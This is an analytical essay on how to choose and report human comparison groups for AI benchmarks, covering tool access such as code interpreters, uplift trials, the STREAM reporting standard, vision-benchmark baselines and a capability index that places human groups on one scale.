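A person who can't program and fails a coding task may lack the ability being tested, or may have it but be unable to show it. If the test is meant to measure reasoning, not knowing Python is an obstacle to showing that ability, like a baby's clumsy hands. If it is meant to measure programming, the failure is like an English speaker's failure to understand Mandarin, which Firestone gives as a case of truly missing knowledge. The distinction is useful because it suggests giving the person another way to show the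 ability, but it doesn't settle which ability the test should measure.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer, and each has a counterpart in the debate about tools.

- Researchers can give machines human limitations. In one study, researchers made image-recognition systems view pictures through a model of the human eye. To make these systems mistake a cat for a dog, the researchers had to change the picture so much that people who saw it briefly made the same mistake. Taking away an AI system's interpreter follows the same logic.
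- They can give people machine limitations. Image-recognition systems confidently labelled some meaningless patterns as objects such as crossword puzzles. When people had to choose from the systems' own labels, they tended to agree with them more often than chance would predict. ABC-Bench did something similar when it made biologists write scripts.
- They can give each side a suitable version of the task, much as psychologists reward children with stickers and adults with money. Letting people use their own tools belongs here.

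These methods can give different answers, so it helps to try more than one. Even a gap that remains after several changes isn't conclusive, because researchers may not have tried the right change. Firestone's example of a lasting difference was that certain image-recognition systems couldn't learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) reexamined this kind of task the same year. Earlier researchers had suggested that a system would need feedback connections like those in the brain, but Funke and colleagues found that these might not be necessary.

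### Published checks for comparing people and machines

Several researchers have turned such lessons into checklists. Funke and colleagues recommend isolating one difference at a time, making test conditions as similar as possible and stating the differences that remain. They also advise researchers to test whether a result holds in other settings, consider whether a task could be solved another way, and watch for human bias in how they interpret the results. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) also calls for matched trials and collecting supplementary data from the human participants. For a test with an interpreter, that data could include whether each person can program and whether they used the interpreter.

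None of the checks determines who should be in the human group. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that critics examine machine performance closely but pay little attention to how researchers choose and score the human equivalent. It warns of "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. A baseline of selected programmers can encourage this mistake if readers assume that it represents people in general.

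A benchmark's official answers may not match what people think. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as humour, morality and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about whether statements were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. An AI system with a perfect score on such a test would count as "above human level" partly because people disagree with the official answers, whether or not those people can program.

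### Where the comparison with human testing fails

When a testing company gives a blind student a screen reader, it assumes the student has the same kind of ability, such as reading comprehension, as everyone else and needs a different way to show it. Researchers can check this, for example by seeing whether scores with the screen reader predict university grades as well as other students' scores do.

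A good accommodation, such as a screen reader, mainly helps people who would otherwise be at a disadvantage and does little for anyone else. A code interpreter isn't much like that, because a coding task disadvantages people who can't program, and an interpreter does nothing for them.

The same test may measure different abilities in people and AI systems. In an experiment by Funke and colleagues, people and an image-recognition system had to tell whether a picture contained a closed shape. People got 88% right and the system got almost 100%. But when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, the system did little better than guessing. Another system, which used only small patches of each picture, scored close to 90%. A system could mostly succeed by finding the loose ends of short lines, even though the task seemed to require looking at the whole shape.

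A reasoning task can have the same weakness. A person can solve SEND + MORE = MONEY by working out which digits are possible, and a program can solve it by trying every combination. Their answers will be the same, but their scores may not measure the same ability, and neither score necessarily predicts success on a problem with too many combinations to search.

DIF analysis works for comparing programmers with non-programmers because researchers can plausibly find people in both groups who reason equally well. To compare a person with an AI system in this way, they would have to know what it means for the two to reason equally well, which is in dispute. If the system found half of the tasks much easier than people did and the other half much harder, researchers would have no sound basis for matching it with a person.

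Ying and colleagues partly address this problem by separating "human-level" from "human-like" performance. A system is human-level on a task if it does as well as people, by any method. It is human-like if its answers, mistakes and uncertainty also resemble theirs. An evaluator can claim that a system solves as many of these tasks as typical adults without a shared construct, but to claim that it reasons as well as they do, the evaluator needs one, or at least evidence that the score means something similar for both.

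The best evidence would come from testing whether scores predict performance on new tasks. In PIAAC, individuals' literacy and numeracy scores had a correlation of 0.87, so a person who did well on one test would very probably do well on the other. AI systems' abilities may not be as closely correlated. Firestone notes that some machines could solve university-level mathematics problems but fail to add up a row of seven ones. Before treating a score on code-free puzzles as a measure of an AI system's reasoning, evaluators should check that it predicts how the system does on other reasoning tasks, including some that no program could solve for it.

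## How the purpose of a comparison decides who belongs in it

Evaluators who agree about what a test measures can still choose different groups of people to compare AI systems with, because they want to support different claims. Google DeepMind wants to know how AI systems compare with people in general, so it proposes a broad sample of adults. METR wants to know how much software work the systems can complete, so it hires engineers.

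Most comparisons with humans support one of four claims: that a system matches people in general, that it can do a job, that it gives an untrained person expert ability, or that it thinks as people do.

### Matching people in general

When a claim compares an AI system with a population, the people tested should be a random sample of that population, with programmers in their true proportion. The people and the system should have the same tools. If the claim is about an ability such as reasoning, neither should be able to run code, because code would help the system but only a few of the people.

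The score should be a percentile, because an average can mislead when some tasks need a rare skill.

Evaluators still have to choose the population. Burnell and colleagues want adults who finished secondary school, while Romero and colleagues prefer the whole world's population but warn that a few large countries, such as India and China, can dominate the result. Romero and colleagues also suggest that students who took the PISA tests may be above the world average in metacognition but below it in knowledge of customs. The same group could therefore set a high standard for one ability and a low one for another.

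If an evaluator tests only programmers and calls them "humans", readers may conclude that a system is worse than most people when it is only worse than a trained minority.

### Doing a job

If the purpose is to judge whether an AI system could replace workers in an occupation, the comparison group should be people in that occupation, working with their usual tools, because an employer would otherwise give them the work. A random sample of adults would make almost any system look ready to replace a programmer. The most useful score is how often a client would accept the result, along with its cost and how long it took. The Remote Labor Index comes close to this.

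Sometimes the evaluator cares about only one part of a job. *TasteVal* (2026) measures research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run. Its 24 human experts had research experience directly related to their tasks, and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code for them, which should make differences in programming skill matter much less. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

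The "expert" score on each task is the best of attempts by at least two people. If two researchers each have an independent 50% chance of succeeding at a task, at least one will succeed 75% of the time. A system could therefore score below this baseline and still match the one researcher an employer would hire.

### Giving an untrained person expert ability

Testing the claim that an AI system makes novices as good as experts requires three groups: novices without the system, novices with it, and experts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes human uplift trials, which compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. Such a trial shows how much the model helps, but not whether it makes novices as good as experts. If novices improve from 5% to 30% with the model and experts score 80%, the model helps substantially, but the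 novices are still far behind.

Both groups of novices should have the resources they would normally use, such as web search, and the experts should have their usual tools. The novices should also resemble the people the claim is about. For example, the Python users in the study by Zhang and colleagues can't stand in for people who have never programmed.

In interviews for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), several people who had run uplift studies said that results also depend significantly on how well participants use AI tools. Some participants may not realise, for instance, that they can upload a photo of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Training helps, but if only the group with AI gets it, the training may also teach them some biology and inflate the AI's apparent benefit. Training both groups avoids much of this.

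A novice using the system might ask the wrong questions or fail to notice a wrong answer, so an evaluator who compares the system only with experts may mislead readers into believing that any novice can now use it to do expert work.

### Thinking as people do

Accuracy is poor evidence that a system solves problems the way people do, because it can get the same answers by a different method. A better score measures whether the system and people make the same mistakes. The people tested have to be able to attempt the tasks, since the errors of someone who fails every question because they don't know Python show no useful pattern. Neither the people nor the system should have a code interpreter.

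*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such a score for questions about images. The score is the number of questions on which a model and the majority of people disagreed, divided by the number expected if the model's errors were random. Suppose people get 80% of two-choice questions right and a model gets 90%. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 26% of the questions (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90). If they disagree on only 13%, the score is 0.5, which means they tend to miss the same questions.

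The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 93.5% right, compared with 81.0% for people under the best viewing conditions. Yet the highest agreement between any model and people was only about 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one person's agreement with the majority of the others averaged 0.63. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores could wrongly conclude that the best model sees images much as people do, only better.

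| Claim | People to test | Tools | Score | What a wrong choice may suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people in general | Random sample of the population | The same for everyone, without code if the claim is about an ability such as reasoning | Percentile | With programmers only: the system is worse than most people |
| Can do a job | People who do that job | Whatever each side normally works with | Share of work a client accepts, with time and cost | With ordinary adults: the system could replace specialists |
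| Gives novices expert ability | Novices with and without the system, and experts | Ordinary resources for novices, usual tools for experts | Improvement, and remaining gap to experts | With experts only: any novice can now do expert work |
| Thinks as people do | People able to attempt the tasks | No interpreter for anyone | Overlap in errors | With accuracy only: a high score means human-like thinking |

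### "Expert" has no agreed meaning

The purpose of a comparison narrows the choice of people but doesn't settle it. Two of the four claims call for experts, and evaluators use that word for very different groups. In *SciPredict* (2026), 74.4% of the people in the expert baseline had doctorates, 17.9% had master's degrees and 7.7% had only bachelor's degrees. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a qualified practitioner is someone who has spent at least two years running A/B tests, which are experiments comparing two versions of a product.

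Fifteen of these practitioners predicted the results of 50 real A/B tests. Despite their relevant experience, they were right only 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and a majority vote among them got 24 of the 50 right. A system slightly better than guessing could truthfully be described as beating experts, so evaluators should also report the score that guessing would get.

### One result used for several claims

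People also reuse results for claims that the original test didn't examine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that leading models are now better than researchers with PhDs at helping people work out laboratory procedures in virology. It cites the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models answer troubleshooting questions by themselves. Good answers are a reason to expect that a model could help someone, but nobody gets help from a model during the test.

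A model working alone can score much higher than novices who use models. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on this test by itself, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). The non-STEM participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored about 28% with help from language models. The comparison is rough because the questions and models may have differed, but it suggests that novices don't automatically get everything a model can offer.

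Stating the purpose in advance would prevent some of this. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state the intent of an evaluation and the contexts it is meant to inform. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* recommends more detail about whom an evaluation is meant to model. But an evaluator can't stop others from citing the result for a different purpose.

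### Groups that are easy to hire or easy to beat

Evaluators may also choose baseliners for practical reasons. Some researchers interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues noted that organisations may use their own employees, or only people with a security clearance. Employees of an AI company may have more technical skill than many of the people who might misuse a model, and people with a clearance may know more about the subject.

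Developers can also be tempted to choose whichever comparison group gives a convenient result for their purpose. A developer advertising a model benefits from comparing it with people who perform poorly, while one trying to show that a model is not dangerous benefits from comparing it with people who perform well, because many safety tests treat expert performance as a warning threshold.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a biology task, and biologists score 40% when they have to write a script but 80% with their usual software. The model outscores the biologists in the first case but not in the second. Evaluators can reduce the temptation to pick whichever comparison gives the result they want by publishing their choice of people and tools before they see any scores.

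### What the STREAM standard requires

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to improve how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, and 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies gave feedback on it. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for including the minimum information and no points for less. The criteria assess how well developers report a test, so a report could get full marks for a badly designed test.

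Three criteria apply when a test has a human baseline.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications, including the field and the education or experience of any experts | How the evaluator recruited them, and likely sampling bias |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Margin of error, reasons for choosing the statistics, and important differences from the AI system's test |
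| Conditions | Time allowed and resources, such as internet access or biological design tools | How the evaluator motivated people, time typically spent per question, and any problems |

A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. STREAM doesn't define "expert", which McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge leaves much room for interpretation. But it gives readers the information they need to judge whether the people in the baseline were suitable.

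Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. All three came out before the standard did, so the developers weren't ignoring rules they knew about.

Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria. At least one report fully met eight of them, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question and fully describing how the developer got the best performance out of the model. Fewer criteria were met for any individual test than across all the reports combined. The Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, and the Claude report no more than 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for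 another.

The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, which change how a reader would see the risk. The model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

Reed and colleagues' own chart also shows how hard it is to add a baseline afterwards. On the virology test, the experts had to select every correct statement, while Gemini had the much easier task of choosing one answer. Reed and colleagues disclose this in the caption. The format can matter a great deal. OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but on the harder one o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

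### Human baselines for vision tests

Poor reporting also occurs outside biology. Kang and colleagues examined the papers that introduced 101 benchmarks for AI systems that answer questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a score. Of those 47, 28 didn't give the number of participants. Only one paper mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the papers.

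To find out whether such details matter, they tested people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and read the question either before the image or only after it. Their average accuracy ranged from 66.9% to 81.0% across these conditions. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who had only a glimpse and read the question afterwards, but only six beat people who read the question first and could take their time. Seven models therefore went from above human level to below it only because people were tested under different conditions.

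The published human score on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, was 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants got at most 60.6%, even though they had only two answers to choose from. One possible reason is that they couldn't zoom in. If so, access to even a tool as simple as a magnifier can decide a comparison.

### What these checks leave out about tool skill

STREAM requires developers to list the resources people had, including tools, but not to report whether people could use them. McCaslin and colleagues' example of excellent reporting describes 15 experts with access to the chemistry programs ChemSketch and PyMOL, but omits whether any of them had used these programs before. Their separate, preliminary guidance on uplift studies recommends reporting participants' experience with AI, but doesn't mention programming. Kang and colleagues recorded 14 items about each benchmark,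 none of which concerned tools.

A report could meet all three of STREAM's criteria for human baselines and still leave out:

- how many baseliners could program or use the other tools provided, and how the evaluator checked
- whether they used those tools during the test
- whether they would normally have used different ones
- how the scores of people with and without the skill differed

These omissions matter most when someone later combines results from many studies.

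### Human groups on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model scores higher if it does better on harder benchmarks, and overlapping results allow comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a March 2026 post by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds people to an earlier version of this scale. The lab collected human scores from published studies, sorted them into groups and entered each group as if it were an AI model.

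| Group | Estimated capability | When leading models pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human, such as online crowd workers | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist, educated in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81. The lab gives a 95% confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for when models will pass the top performers, but the interval does not include uncertainty about how good those people are. That uncertainty is considerable, because the group consists of the best player on one benchmark and, on another, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

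The other groups also have very few results, typically two to four each. One score for skilled generalists comes from a single computer science PhD student. Two groups of "domain experts" scored 81.2% and 69.7% on the same science test, GPQA Diamond, so a model that scored 75% would rank above one group and below the other. One of the two committee scores measures how often finance experts agreed with one another, not how well they did the tasks.

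The lab also left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, because they are easy for people but hard for AI. When it included them, average people ranked above domain experts. Average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for humans, while the experts had mostly taken difficult scientific ones. Removing those benchmarks gives a more sensible ranking, but it also removes many tasks that need no special training. The claim that models passed the average human in 2022 therefore applies only to technical and scientific tests.

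One reader of the lab's post objected that AI systems can't have surpassed average people and experts, who are still employable. The lab replied that its results cover only specific, closed-ended benchmark tasks. Both are right, but the objection shows how easily readers can mistake a benchmark result for a claim about jobs when it uses a label such as "Domain Expert".

Tools make the scale even harder to interpret. The committee that solved 35% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, consisted of teams totalling about 40 people, who had internet access and four and a half hours. On OSWorld, which tests how well people and AI systems operate computer programs, the skilled generalists were computer science students who didn't know the software. Their unfamiliarity partly explains their score of 72.4%, and regular users might have done much better.

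The scale has no separate place for tools, so any help they give counts as capability. The underlying model predicts a score, s, from a group's capability, C, and a benchmark's difficulty, D. If every benchmark separates strong and weak test-takers equally sharply, a simple version is

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s))

In an earlier example, biologists scored 35% when they had to write a script and 85% with a design tool. If that were their only test, their estimated capability would be 2.35 points higher with the tool, which is more than the 1.99-point gap between the lab's Average Human and Domain Expert. The exact shift would vary because real benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate test-takers, but changing the tool could move the same people from one level of expertise to another.

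The lab lists tool access among the sources of noise in its data, alongside sample size, pay and time limits. More data would average out random noise, but not a consistent difference between groups. If committees usually have the internet and crowd workers usually don't, the scale will exaggerate the gap between them however many studies it includes. It would be better to enter "biologists writing scripts" and "biologists using design software" as separate groups. To do that, the lab would need the original studies to report which tools people had and whether they could use them.
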